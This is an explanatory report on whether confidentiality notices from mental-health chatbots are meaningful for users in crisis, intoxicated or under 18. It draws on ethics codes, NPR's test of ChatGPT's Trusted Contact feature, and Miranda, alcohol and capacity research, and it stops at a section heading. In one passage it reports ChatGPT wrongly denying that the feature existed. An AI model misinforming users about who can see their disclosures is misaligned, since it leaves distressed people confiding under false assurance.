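# Confidentiality notices for people who come to a mental-health chatbot in crisis, intoxicated or underage

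## What a confidentiality notice is for, and when a chatbot user meets it

A mental-health chatbot is a program that talks with people, by text or voice, about how they feel. Most programs built for this purpose follow scripts that clinicians wrote. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 national survey in which 22% of US adults said they had used a chatbot advertised as a mental-health tool. Many people now use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for the same purpose, although companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft state that these products are not mental-health services. These chatbots run on large language models, software that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject.

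Depending on the product, the company behind either kind of program may pass a user's conversation, or an alert about it, to a human reviewer, a parent, a contact the user has chosen or the emergency services. This is called escalation. A service's limits of confidentiality are the circumstances in which it will escalate, and a confidentiality notice states those limits.

### Why anyone warns a person before they speak

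Confidentiality is the duty not to pass on what somebody has disclosed in trust. The US Supreme Court gave the reason for it in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, a 1996 case about a therapist's session notes. *Necessary Secrets*, an ethics course for therapists, quotes the Court's reasoning that people in therapy discuss matters that could embarrass or disgrace them. The mere possibility of disclosure may therefore keep them from developing the trust that treatment needs.

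Even so, therapists do not promise complete secrecy. They may have to break a confidence when a client is in danger, and a client who does not know this may learn it only when police or relatives arrive. Because people cannot take back what they have disclosed, they need a warning beforehand to decide how much to say, and to whom. Some will talk anyway, perhaps because they want someone to step in, while others will hold back a detail or look for a different listener. The warning also keeps the service from misleading people, since inviting confidences without mentioning the exceptions implies more secrecy than the service will provide.

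Confidentiality notices are part of informed consent, the principle that a person's agreement counts only if they know what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. In therapy, informed consent also covers fees, methods and risks. The limits of confidentiality are a special case because they affect what the client will say from the first minute.

### The professional rule: at the outset, and again

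The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, requires psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality at the start of the relationship and again as new circumstances warrant (Ethics Code, Standard 4.02).

The APA is revising the code. The December 2024 draft of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) moves the rule to Standard 5.01(a) but still requires psychologists to discuss confidentiality and its limits at the outset and afterwards as new or changing circumstances warrant. The draft drew more than 2,650 comments, according to a notice from the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025). The APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for its August 2026 convention, still lists a session on the "current draft", so the older standard appears to remain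 in force.

Under other parts of the draft, psychologists give people the information they need for consent before providing a service, in language they can reasonably understand, and give them a chance to ask questions. The information includes who will have access to what the client discloses. Consent is "a continuous and voluntary process", so psychologists update the information when the circumstances behind the original consent change. They may disclose information without consent only where the law requires it or permits it for a valid purpose. The first such purpose the draft lists is protection from harm.

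Counsellors work to a similar rule. In the draft revision of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics*, informed consent is an ongoing part of counselling. Counsellors explain clients' rights, including confidentiality and its limits, both in writing and aloud, and document these discussions throughout the relationship. The association has announced the final version for autumn 2026 on its *ACA Code of Ethics* page. It plans to address artificial intelligence mainly in separate guidelines that it can amend more quickly, as NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* explains. The standards for human service professionals, reprinted in a textbook's *Appendix B*, are stricter about timing, since clients must learn the limits of confidentiality before the helping relationship begins.

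The second half of the rule, "and again", matters most for someone in crisis. Suppose a client hears at the first session that the therapist may break confidence if the client's life is in danger. The client has come about trouble at work, so the exception seems to concern other people. Ten sessions later the client begins to talk about wanting to die. The circumstances have clearly changed, because the exception may soon apply. A therapist who follows the rule would bring up the limits again at that point, if doing so is feasible and safe.

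The rule itself lets psychologists omit the discussion when it is "not feasible or is contraindicated", that is, when circumstances do not allow it or when it would do harm. An acute emergency could meet either description, so the codes do not oblige a therapist to recite exceptions to a person in immediate danger. They do make repeating the exceptions the default, so a therapist who omits them needs a reason.

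The codes bind members of a profession, not software companies. The APA draft does cover psychologists who help design conversational AI, and it would require those who recommend software to clients to tell them what they reasonably know about its limits of confidentiality, including possible access by third parties. Somebody who downloads a chatbot without a psychologist's advice gets no such explanation unless the company supplies one. The professional rule is useful here because people who hear disclosures in their work have thought carefully about when to explain the limits of confidentiality.

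### Four tests of meaningful notice

No code sets out a checklist for chatbot notices, but the elements of informed consent provide a workable standard. Under that standard, a notice is meaningful only if it comes before the disclosure, the person takes it in and understands it, and it leaves them a choice they can use.

Timing is the easiest of these requirements to check, because an outsider can open the product and see whether the notice comes before or after the conversation. It has to come before a disclosure because people can't take back what they have said, which is why the APA draft has psychologists explain the limits "as early as is feasible". The notice can also be repeated later. If it appears just before a person reveals a suicide plan, it is still in time, and the person can probably connect it more easily with what they are about to say.

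A person has taken in a notice if they have read or heard it. A therapist can see whether a client is listening. The requirement that counsellors go through the information aloud as well as on paper makes it harder for a client to sign without hearing it. A link beneath a sign-up button gives less assurance, since the company knows at most that the user pressed the button.

A user can read a confidentiality notice without understanding it. The earlier edition of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* directs counsellors to use clear language and to arrange help, such as an interpreter, for clients who have difficulty understanding it. A chatbot user might read that the company "may share information to protect safety" without realising that this could mean a message to their mother. A notice is adequate only if, after reading it, the person can say roughly who could learn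 what, and when. Understanding also depends on the person's state. Decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, appreciate, reason and express a choice about a particular decision, can fall during a crisis and return afterwards.

A usable choice is one the person could realistically make at that moment. Both professions treat consent as voluntary, and counsellors respect a client's freedom to enter or leave the relationship. If the only alternative to accepting the terms is to close the app and be alone at two in the morning, the choice has little practical value. A better choice might let the user keep talking without giving certain details, change who would receive an alert, or move to another service whose limits they prefer.

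The standard also covers people under 18 and adults who cannot legally consent. Under the APA draft, psychologists still explain the service to clients who cannot consent for themselves and seek their assent, meaning the client's own agreement alongside that of whoever consents for them. The counsellors' draft is similar for minors and incapacitated adults. In both professions, then, people who cannot legally consent should still get an explanation, adapted for them.

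### What a new user sees

In September 2026 the US public broadcaster NPR tested how a new ChatGPT user would learn about Trusted Contact, an optional feature that alerts someone the user has named if ChatGPT detects a serious safety risk. OpenAI had launched the feature in May. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, already used ChatGPT but had never seen a prompt about it, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes how she then turned to her colleague Megan Lim, a producer who had never used the chatbot.

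Lim opened the app on her phone and set up an account. Neither the welcome screen nor the setup process mentioned Trusted Contact. The app had her pick a voice and asked what she would like to chat about. When she asked about the feature directly, ChatGPT replied that it could not see a general feature of that sort and that she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee insisted that she meant OpenAI's ChatGPT. It then said that users had to turn the feature on in Settings, and that ChatGPT could not notify anyone unless they did.

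The test was small and has an important flaw. Lim was using voice mode, where Trusted Contact does not work, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR. That may explain the first answer, although the exchange NPR printed does not include that reason. Raila also said that when a person is typing and ChatGPT detects suicidal thoughts and significant emotional distress, it "may" suggest setting up the feature. She described adoption as good but gave no number.

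NPR's finding is also about an opt-in feature, so the silence about Trusted Contact at sign-up did not reduce Lim's privacy. A user who has never named a contact has nobody for the feature to alert, but has lost the chance to arrange help in advance. The exchange that followed is more troubling for confidentiality. A user who is unsure who might learn of a conversation will ask the chatbot, and the first answer Lim got was wrong about the product as a whole. If the chatbot erred in the same direction about an alert that was switched on, the user would be disclosing under a false assurance.

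Users have to look for ChatGPT's other limits of confidentiality in separate documents. According to Kwesi and colleagues, OpenAI's privacy policies allow the company to collect prompts and responses and to share data with affiliates, vendors, service providers and law enforcement. They also quote the privacy policy of Replika, a companion chatbot that its company has advertised as a way to calm anxiety. Under that policy, the company keeps personal information for as long as necessary to fulfil the purposes for which it was collected. This wording would not help a distressed person work out who could read a message they send tonight.

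### What users believe they have agreed to

Kwesi and colleagues have looked most closely at users' own expectations. In August and September 2024, they interviewed 21 adults in the United States who used a general-purpose chatbot, most often ChatGPT, for mental-health support at least once a month. They found participants through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and kept the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. They held each interview over video for about 45 minutes, then sorted the transcripts by theme.

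Seven of the 21 participants assumed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covered their conversations. The law applies to certain health-care providers and their business partners, but not to most chatbot companies. One participant recalled signing confidentiality documents with every therapist she had seen. She had never done so with ChatGPT, but said of an equivalent promise: "I assume that's on what I click to agree and submit."

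The terms she clicked on did not promise a therapist's confidentiality, and she also overestimated what therapists promise. She remembered that a therapist "can't say any of this information", but therapists may disclose it to protect a client from harm. A user with this belief expects absolute secrecy from a chatbot service that offers less confidentiality than a therapist does, and the service does not correct the belief if it says nothing at sign-up.

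Seventeen participants had only vague notions of how the companies stored or used what they wrote. Thirteen said they never read privacy policies, and only five described trying to. Ten found the policies cumbersome or uninformative, including a woman who said they were usually 18 pages long and thought the companies did this on purpose. The group was too small for these counts to serve as national rates, but they agree with older research that Kwesi and colleagues cite. Lorrie Cranor and Aleecia McDonald estimated that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take an impractical amount of time. In surveys by Joseph Turow, 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy does not share their information with other companies. On that evidence, the existence of a policy can make people feel safer than its contents justify. Whether clicking on unread terms legally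 binds users is a separate question from whether it informed them.

Despite their lack of knowledge, none of the 21 participants wanted to stop using their chatbot. Seven accepted that harm was possible but valued the immediate relief more. Kwesi and colleagues call this an "emergency privacy trade-off", in which someone who badly needs help gives little weight to what might happen to their information later. The researchers did not observe anyone in a crisis, so the idea rests partly on other research into depression and decision-making. It is still plausible, and one participant said that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN" (a tool that hides a user's internet connection).

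Nine participants also wanted the chatbot to notice when a conversation turned to mental health and then offer a privacy prompt or a way to keep the exchange temporary. One imagined a pop-up asking whether she wished to proceed. Building on this idea, Kwesi and colleagues proposed a gentle message at signs of serious distress, saying that the chatbot is not a licensed therapist and linking to confidential crisis support. This message would correct a false belief about who the user is talking to, but it would leave out who else might learn what the user had just written.

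The study had no participants under 18, did not examine intoxication, and relied on what people remembered about their own habits. Participants mostly feared employers, insurers and hackers, whereas a person in crisis may worry far more about a parent or the police. The interviews also took place well before OpenAI launched Trusted Contact. They show how easily an adult can use a chatbot for emotional support for months while misunderstanding its privacy, but they are weaker evidence of how common each misunderstanding is.

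### How many people are in this position

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

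The post's percentages are small but represent a large number of people. The post gives no user total, but Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) put it at more than 800 million a week. At that total, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000, with some overlap between the groups. NPR's September 2026 estimate of more than a million weekly users was still based on OpenAI's data from the previous autumn. The post has no figures for users who are intoxicated or under 18.

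OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change its estimates considerably. It expected the estimates to shift as its methods improved. It compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A calculation with invented accuracy figures shows how strong this effect is. If 1.2 million of 800 million users express suicidal planning or intent in a given week, a detector that is right 99% of the time, both for them and for everyone else, would pick out about 1.19 million of them. It would also flag 1% of the remaining 798.8 million, or about 8 million, so only about one flagged user in eight would have expressed suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI has not published figures that would show how its own system compares, and it may trade missed cases against false alarms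 quite differently. If a detector triggers a confidentiality notice, most of the people who see it might be writing a novel, asking for a friend or having a bad day, so the wording would have to make sense to them too.

According to the same post, OpenAI had changed how it handled these conversations by training the model to recognise distress and point people towards professional care, widening access to crisis hotlines, and routing sensitive conversations to safer models. The listed changes did not include telling users who else might see the exchange.

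### The time between sign-up and crisis

A notice at sign-up has the advantage of reaching most people when they are calm. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer Trusted Contact to all users before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside heard in focus groups that people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. She found the set-up simple when she tried it, but thought she might have struggled if she had been very upset.

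Most people do not sign up for a chatbot to talk about suicide. Someone may open an account for help with coursework, accept the terms and use the chatbot for two years before typing that they want to die. Even if they read the onboarding notice carefully, they had no reason at the time to remember the part about emergencies. The service may also have changed since then. A person who joined in 2024 could not have learned about Trusted Contact at sign-up, because it did not exist until May 2026. Under the psychologists' rule, a change in either the person's use of the chatbot or the service itself would be grounds for discussing the limits of confidentiality again.

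The onboarding notice can come too early to help long-standing users, but some people see it only minutes before they disclose something. They may have downloaded the app in the middle of a crisis, while drunk, or at 15 after a fight at home. The notice then comes in time, but they have to get past it to reach the help they came for, and they may be in no state to read it.

A therapist closes this gap by watching the client and returning to confidentiality when the conversation changes. Chatbots already do part of this. OpenAI's systems look for signs of suicidal thinking in what users type, and according to Raila, ChatGPT may respond by suggesting a Trusted Contact. OpenAI could also state its limits of confidentiality at that point, but the user would be reading them while in distress, when their attention and judgement may be reduced.

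## What a person in acute distress or intoxicated can take in

Distress reduces attention and judgement to different degrees, depending on the person and the kind of crisis. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked 53 US adults to describe one occasion when they had turned to a chatbot, most often ChatGPT, in a mental-health crisis. For 40%, the trigger involved another person, such as a partner's infidelity, a family fight or a father's death. For 28%, an existing condition had got worse, and 25% felt overwhelmed by life in general. Only four described themselves as actively suicidal at the time.

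Respondents also explained why they chose a chatbot over a person. About a third had no professional or friend they could reach, a third feared that people would judge them, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. One respondent had no support apart from a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. Another was in distress over being LGBTQ+, had not come out to family or friends, and lived in a homophobic area. If a notice mentions only that the service may alert "someone", it leaves out who that would be, which is what these two people most need to know because the obvious contact is a person they were trying to avoid.

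Forty-four percent of respondents used the chatbot to vent. They described telling it everything they felt, and a person in that frame of mind has little reason to stop and read small print. But the survey did not test comprehension. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit, and respondents spent about 45 minutes writing down what they remembered. The sample probably leaves out people who were too ill to take part or too drunk while using the chatbot to remember it.

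### Four abilities, applied to one sentence

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso divided decision-making capacity into understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Emergency doctors also use a four-part test. *The Capacity Conundrum in Emergency Medicine* explains it for cases where a patient, sometimes intoxicated, wants to refuse tests or leave.

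Suppose a chatbot displays this notice: "We may alert someone if we think you are in danger." To understand it, a user has to work out that "we" means a company, that "someone" could be a parent, a chosen contact or the police, and that "may" means the company decides whether to alert them. The usual way to check understanding is to ask the person to restate the information in their own words.

Appreciation concerns what people believe about their own case. A user might repeat the sentence perfectly and still think it is about other people, because they do not regard wanting to die as being "in danger" or are sure that nobody would come. A user with persecutory delusions could wrongly conclude that the alert has already gone out.

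Reasoning means comparing the options and their likely consequences. Someone who can think only about getting through the next ten minutes may not compare them at all. A person can also reason soundly and still make a choice that a doctor or a relative would regret.

Expressing a choice is usually the easiest of the four abilities, but in a chat window it depends partly on the software. If the only button is "Continue", the company cannot tell whether a user accepted the possibility of an alert or just wanted to close the box. A choice also has to last long enough to act on, and a very drunk user may change their mind from one message to the next.

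Capacity is specific to a decision, so the same user may be able to decide whether to mention a quarrel but unable to weigh up a visit from the police. The test also assumes that the person has received adequate information. Even a calm, sober user could not learn from the sample sentence who would receive the alert, so the company would have to fix the wording before anyone could blame a misunderstanding on the user's state of mind.

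### Stress and police rights warnings

Some of the closest experimental evidence concerns the warning that US police give suspects. Since the Supreme Court's 1966 ruling in *Miranda v. Arizona*, police have had to tell suspects in custody, before questioning them, that they may stay silent, that the authorities can use anything they say against them, and that they may have a lawyer, free if they cannot afford one. Like a confidentiality notice, the warning is meant to let people decide what to disclose before they disclose it, and they receive it at a bad moment.

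In 2012 Kyle Scherr and Stephanie Madon tested how well college students understood their Miranda rights after being accused of misconduct. According to Smalarz, Scherr and Kassin (2016), in *Miranda at 50*, the stress lowered the students' comprehension scores to the level of adult psychiatric patients and of adults with a diagnosis of psychosis. Kelley and colleagues, who reviewed research on how people understand rights warnings, also compared the stressed students' scores to those of juveniles. These results suggest that intelligent adults under pressure can lose much of their usual advantage in understanding a warning.

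Other experiments have found the same effect. In *An examination of factors that influence suspects' Miranda comprehension*, Scherr (2011) accused some participants of cheating but not others, then gave everyone four comprehension tests. Stress reduced comprehension, and he found no sign that the size of the effect depended on whether people heard the rights or read them.

In *Decrements in Miranda Abilities*, Rogers, Gillard and colleagues (2011) had some of 123 undergraduates steal a watch in a mock crime, then apprehended them. These students remembered less of the Miranda warning than the control group and reasoned less well about it, by 0.58 to 0.75 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average student in the mock-crime group did worse than roughly 72% to 77% of the controls. Within the mock-crime group, students whose anxiety rose sharply did worse than those who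 stayed fairly calm.

Rogers and colleagues also varied the length of the warning, but a 124-word version worked no better than a 228-word one. Content mattered more, since stress generally reduced what students retained about lawyers and free legal help more than what they retained about the familiar right to silence. Chatbot users probably know roughly that talking about suicide can lead someone to respond. Most won't know whom the company contacts or whether a human reads the conversation first, and stressed students tended to forget information that was new to them.

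However, White (2023), in *Guilt Status and Stress on Miranda Decision-making*, found no significant effect of stress on comprehension of Miranda rights or on willingness to give them up. This was a student honours project, and White noted its limitations, so it is weaker evidence than the published experiments.

Stress also appears to make people think more about the short term. Kassin and colleagues (2025), reviewing the science of police-induced confessions, describe a general preference for immediate outcomes that becomes stronger in stressful situations. Smalarz and her co-authors cite a study of 80 defendants awaiting trial, only about half of whom had considered the long-term risks of waiving their rights. Many had worried more about the immediate consequences of refusing to talk. The "emergency privacy trade-off" that Kwesi and colleagues proposed for chatbot users involves a similar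 choice between getting relief now and avoiding exposure later.

### Depression and other illness

Findings on depression are less clear. Kelley and colleagues point out that slowed thinking and hopelessness could weaken a person's motivation to consider their rights. Yet the few studies that looked for a link between depression or anxiety and comprehension found none in young people.

Adults in psychiatric hospitals have done worse. In one study, inpatients with psychotic or mood disorders (which include severe depression) understood the rights to silence and counsel less well than those with substance use disorders. Two studies linked symptoms of psychosis to poorer comprehension even after allowing for IQ, while another attributed the differences to cognitive ability and schooling.

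These comparisons group people by diagnosis or symptom, not by whether they were suicidal at the time, so they cannot show how a suicidal crisis affects comprehension. A suicidal statement alone is therefore weak evidence that the person who typed it cannot understand a notice. Hallucinations or badly disorganised thinking would be stronger evidence.

### From the interview room to the chat window

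A chatbot user has usually opened the app by choice and isn't accused of anything, so they don't have the stress of an accused student facing an investigator who may punish them. But their distress may be far deeper than an ethics committee would let researchers induce, and it may have lasted for weeks. The effect in chatbot users could therefore be smaller or larger than in the laboratory.

In the experiments, researchers also showed participants the warning and tested them on it, but many chatbot users will never have opened a notice that sits behind a link.

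Chatbots have one advantage over police officers, except in voice mode, because users can read a notice at their own pace and scroll back. Several studies in the review by Kelley and colleagues found that people understood written rights better than spoken ones, sometimes much better. Speech becomes hard to follow somewhere above 150 to 200 words a minute, and in one study Canadian police read out the right to silence at an average of 263.

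In three studies, people understood simpler rights warnings no better than harder ones. Repetition also did little to improve comprehension. When researchers gave pretrial detainees five versions of the warning in one sitting, with other tasks in between, fewer than a third of those who started with low scores improved. Some came away with new mistakes, such as believing they could take back a statement if the police had deceived them.

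The detainees in that experiment heard differently worded warnings close together, and nothing in their situation had changed between them. A chatbot that repeated one notice when a user first mentioned suicide would connect the information to something the user had just said. The detainee study is good reason for a company not to assume that users will understand a notice after seeing it a second or third time, but it doesn't show whether repeating it at a relevant moment would help.

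How police introduce the warning also matters. In a 2013 experiment by Scherr and Madon, 81% of innocent participants waived their rights when the researchers played down the importance of the waiver, compared with 62% when they stressed it. Participants who heard the rights described as unimportant also understood them less well. A chatbot company could produce a similar effect by putting its notice under a heading such as "Just a quick reminder".

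In another experiment, 17% of participants waived their rights when researchers asked directly whether they wanted to, compared with 86% when researchers read the warning and went straight on to questions. A notice with an empty message box beneath it is more like the second procedure. The percentages should not be applied to chatbot users, because a suspect has good reasons to stay silent, whereas a person in crisis has usually come to talk. But the experiment shows that people readily go along with a conversation that has already moved on, so continued typing is poor evidence that a user has made a decision.

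### What alcohol does to comprehension

In 1990 the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs argued that alcohol narrows attention, so drunk people respond to whatever is most prominent at the moment and think less about later consequences. They called this alcohol myopia. For a user who is drunk and in despair, the pain and the next reply on the screen are prominent, while a phone call to their mother tomorrow morning is remote, even if they read about it a minute ago.

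*The Impact of Intoxication in the Interrogation Room*, a research project at Florida International University, applied the theory to drunk suspects, whom US police routinely question. Mindthoff, Evans and colleagues (2022) then tested it in *The detrimental impact of alcohol intoxication on facets of Miranda comprehension*, randomly assigning 136 people to drink alcohol, drink a placebo they believed was alcoholic, or stay sober. The 51 who drank alcohol reached a mean breath alcohol concentration of 0.07%, slightly below the 0.08% limit for driving in most of the United States.

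Even at that level, drinkers understood the warnings less well than both other groups. The placebo group did not show the same loss, so the drinkers' belief that they were drunk cannot explain it. The difference between the groups accounted for about 14% of the variation in understanding after the researchers adjusted for verbal ability (partial eta squared = .14), which psychologists conventionally call a large effect.

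The drinkers did not do significantly worse at recognising the rights or appreciating how they work. On tests of this type, people show understanding by paraphrasing a warning, but for recognition they only have to pick out statements with the same meaning. A mildly drunk user might therefore choose the correct explanation of a notice from a list but struggle to explain it themselves. A company that relied on an "I understand" button would not detect this difficulty.

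The result for appreciation fits poorly with alcohol myopia, which predicts that drunk people lose sight of remote consequences. However, a sample of this size could have missed a modest effect, and the laboratory volunteers faced no real interrogation. The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that moderate drinking impairs people's ability to work out what a warning means.

It is also uncertain whether alcohol makes people reveal more. *Under the influence and under arrest* (Evans, 2024) describes an experiment in which some students drank enough vodka to reach an alcohol level of about 0.08% before an interrogation about cheating. Around two-thirds of the sober students said something suggestive of guilt. The drunk students did so more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

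### Severe intoxication

Researchers cannot safely get volunteers as drunk as some people get by themselves, but hospitals see people that drunk. In *A brief assessment of capacity to consent instrument*, Martel, Klein and colleagues (2018) tested 415 of these patients in the emergency department of a busy county hospital. Their average alcohol concentration was 227 milligrams per decilitre, nearly three times the usual driving limit. A trained research associate took each patient through ten questions designed to assess capacity to consent to research. Sixteen patients (3.9%) passed by answering all ten correctly.

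The 96% figure does not show how many drunk chatbot users would fail to understand a notice. Consenting to research involves more information than a warning about alerts, and a patient who missed one question out of ten failed the test. Such a patient might well understand that a company could call the police. Chatbot users also have to be sober enough to unlock a phone and type, which rules out some emergency department patients.

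Blood alcohol concentration is an imperfect guide to who will pass the capacity test. The 16 patients who passed had a lower average concentration than the rest, but it was still 182 milligrams per decilitre, more than twice the driving limit. An earlier study, from 2015, gave the same test to 19 frequent emergency patients with severe alcohol use disorders, and 16 of them passed, according to Relias Media's *Can Intoxicated Patients Provide Informed Consent for Research?* The study found no relationship between concentration and capacity.

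Martel told Relias Media that the 2015 result contradicted his clinical experience. He considered his own study more widely applicable because it took intoxicated patients as they arrived, without selecting for a history of heavy drinking. Tolerance may explain part of the difference, since long-term heavy drinkers can function at alcohol concentrations that would leave an occasional drinker barely able to speak. A chatbot company would not normally know a user's alcohol concentration or drinking history.

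All of these studies concern alcohol. People also use chatbots after taking cannabis, sedatives, stimulants or several drugs together, which may affect reading and memory differently.

### Reading a notice and then losing it

Martel and colleagues went back to 287 of their patients after the patients had sobered up, and 182 (63%) did not remember completing the questionnaire. Of the 16 patients who had passed the capacity test, only eight could recall the consent process. In his interview with Relias Media, Martel asked whether consent can be meaningful if the patient had capacity for a while but cannot remember the encounter.

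*Shades of grey*, an article on alcohol-related brain damage, describes capacity as the ability to "understand, retain, use and weigh" the relevant information. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person who can retain the information only briefly may still be able to make the decision. On that view, a drunk user who understood the notice and chose to keep talking did make a choice, even if they have forgotten it by morning.

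The user's choice covers only the conversation in which they made it. If they return the next evening, sober and with no memory of the notice, they are again disclosing without knowing the limits of confidentiality. If a parent receives an alert in the meantime and asks about it the next day, the user will feel betrayed by a service that, as far as they know, never warned them, even though the company's records would show that it had.

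A written notice reduces this problem if it stays in the conversation, where the user can find it again in the morning. If the notice is a pop-up that vanishes after one tap, the user has to remember what it said. The same is true of a spoken notice in voice mode, unless the app keeps a transcript. Severe distress without alcohol may cause a milder form of the problem, since the students in the mock-crime experiment by Rogers and colleagues remembered less of a warning they had just received.

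### Why companies should presume capacity

This evidence does not entitle a company to treat every distressed or drunk user as unable to decide anything. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough to establish a lack of capacity. Doctors in the United States start from a similar presumption.

The presumption of capacity extends to people who have been drinking. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, written for ambulance crews, stresses that patients may retain capacity after using alcohol or illicit drugs, and that no laboratory value can determine whether they have. A patient with high tolerance may decide competently at a high blood alcohol level, while a dependent drinker whose level has dropped may be delirious from withdrawal. According to *Shades of grey*, alcohol dependence alone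 is generally not enough to impair capacity.

*High-Risk Patient Refusals* recommends that, after a thorough assessment in person, crews restrain and hold a patient who lacks capacity or whose capacity is in question. Courts have accepted rights waivers from very drunk suspects, but the legal validity of a waiver doesn't show that the suspect understood it.

Individuals also vary a lot around the group averages. In the mock-crime experiment, the same normal-curve calculation implies that about a quarter of the stressed students did better than the average calm student. The figures don't justify telling an individual user that they are too upset to understand.

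Suicidal people may have thought about the consequences of disclosure more carefully than other users. Someone who has been through an involuntary hospital admission may know better than the company what an alert could lead to, including a police visit, lost wages or a bill. If they leave details out of a chat for those reasons, they are showing both appreciation and reasoning, as Appelbaum and Grisso use the terms.

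Ajmani and colleagues provide some support for this view. They concluded that turning to a chatbot in a crisis was a deliberate attempt to get help, and 60% of respondents said they then used a coping skill, sought professional care or talked to a peer. One clinician they interviewed said that people often contemplate suicide and getting help at the same time. However, fear of police or hospital was not among respondents' three most common reasons for choosing a chatbot. The survey is therefore better evidence that people in crisis make choices than that they weigh the risk of an emergency response.

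A person who is presumed to have capacity may be able to weigh up an alert but not know that one is possible. If most distressed users can decide for themselves, a company has all the more reason to give them the facts in a form they can use.

### What the text of a message reveals

Unlike a therapist, a text chatbot cannot see or hear the user. It has only the user's current message, the time it was sent and any earlier messages. These can reveal the most important fact when the user states it directly, for example by typing "I'm drunk" or "I want to die".

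Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, examined how language models deal with such messages. They selected 2,252 messages from 12 public datasets and labelled each as no crisis or one of six kinds of crisis, including suicidal ideation, anxiety crisis and substance abuse or withdrawal. They checked three models' labels against those of four human experts, then assessed how five models replied to 2,046 of the messages. Several models responded fairly reliably to explicit disclosures, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. Newer models may do better.

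Even a perfectly accurate label for a message would not show whether the sender can take in a confidentiality notice. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues designed their categories to classify short messages and do not present them as diagnoses. A message about alcohol withdrawal might come from someone who is sober and describing something that happened last year. A user having a panic attack may understand exactly who could receive an alert, and a user whose messages look calm may remember nothing the next day.

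People also disguise questions about themselves as questions about someone else. One respondent to the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, whose depression had worsened despite medication, asked the chatbot how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. A person who writes this way may want information without revealing that the question is about them, and could be alarmed if the chatbot replied that it had recognized this.

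Intoxication is hard to judge even face to face. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare* describes a 1977 Finnish study in which emergency physicians correctly identified only 28% of patients with a moderate blood alcohol concentration (0.06% to 0.10%) and 54% of those with a high one (0.11% to 0.15%). Those doctors could see how a patient walked and smell their breath. A chatbot might detect misspellings or a late hour, but phones correct spelling automatically, and people also mistype when they are tired, dyslexic, crying or writing in a second language.

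A chatbot could ask whether the user has been drinking, or ask them to say in their own words who might learn of the conversation. The second question would be more useful, because it tests understanding directly and doesn't require the user to admit anything. But each extra question delays the help a distressed person came for. One survey respondent grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

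## Users under 18: understanding the notice, and alerts that go to parents

A teenager can misread a confidentiality notice even when calm and sober, and alerts about teenagers often go to a parent. Many young people may need such a notice. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which nearly one in five US teenagers and young adults used AI for mental-health advice.

### What young people understand of a rights warning

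In *Juveniles' Capacities to Waive Miranda Rights* (1980), Thomas Grisso compared how well 431 young people in the juvenile justice system around St Louis and 260 adults, many of them on parole, understood the Miranda warning. He asked them to put each of its four parts into their own words. About 55% of the juveniles showed no understanding of at least one part, compared with 23% of the adults. Only 21% of the juveniles and 42% of the adults explained all four parts adequately.

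The gap was widest among participants aged 14 and under, who understood the warning clearly less well than adults. So did 15- and 16-year-olds with low IQ scores. Others aged 15 and 16 understood it about as well as adults, but that still leaves considerable room for misunderstanding.

Some of the mistakes were about how the legal system works, not just vocabulary. Many of the young people thought a right was something the authorities allowed and could take back, and some believed that defence lawyers help only the innocent. A 13-year-old who reads that "trained reviewers" may look at a chat could similarly misunderstand whom the reviewers work for, or assume that the reviewers would ask permission before contacting a parent.

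Later research found a similar pattern by age. Grisso, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues (2003) tested 927 people aged 11 to 17 and 466 aged 18 to 24 for competence to stand trial. This requires more than understanding a warning, since a defendant has to follow proceedings and work with a lawyer. About a third of the 11- to 13-year-olds and a fifth of the 14- and 15-year-olds did as badly as seriously mentally ill adults whom a court would probably find incompetent. The 16- and 17-year-olds did about as well as the young adults. Jodi Viljoen and Ronald Roesch (2005) studied 152 defendants aged 11 to 17 and also found weaker legal understanding among the younger ones. Cognitive ability accounted for part of the difference.

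A warning written for juveniles is not necessarily simple. Richard Rogers, who led the mock-crime experiment with undergraduates, had earlier collected 122 juvenile versions of the Miranda warning from across the United States. They ranged from 52 to 526 words.

Young people in detention differ from other teenagers, often in schooling and verbal ability, so these percentages don't apply to chatbot users. They also took the tests outside any real interrogation, and a frightened 14-year-old would probably do worse, because stress reduced comprehension even in college students.

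### Privacy notices and the two kinds of privacy

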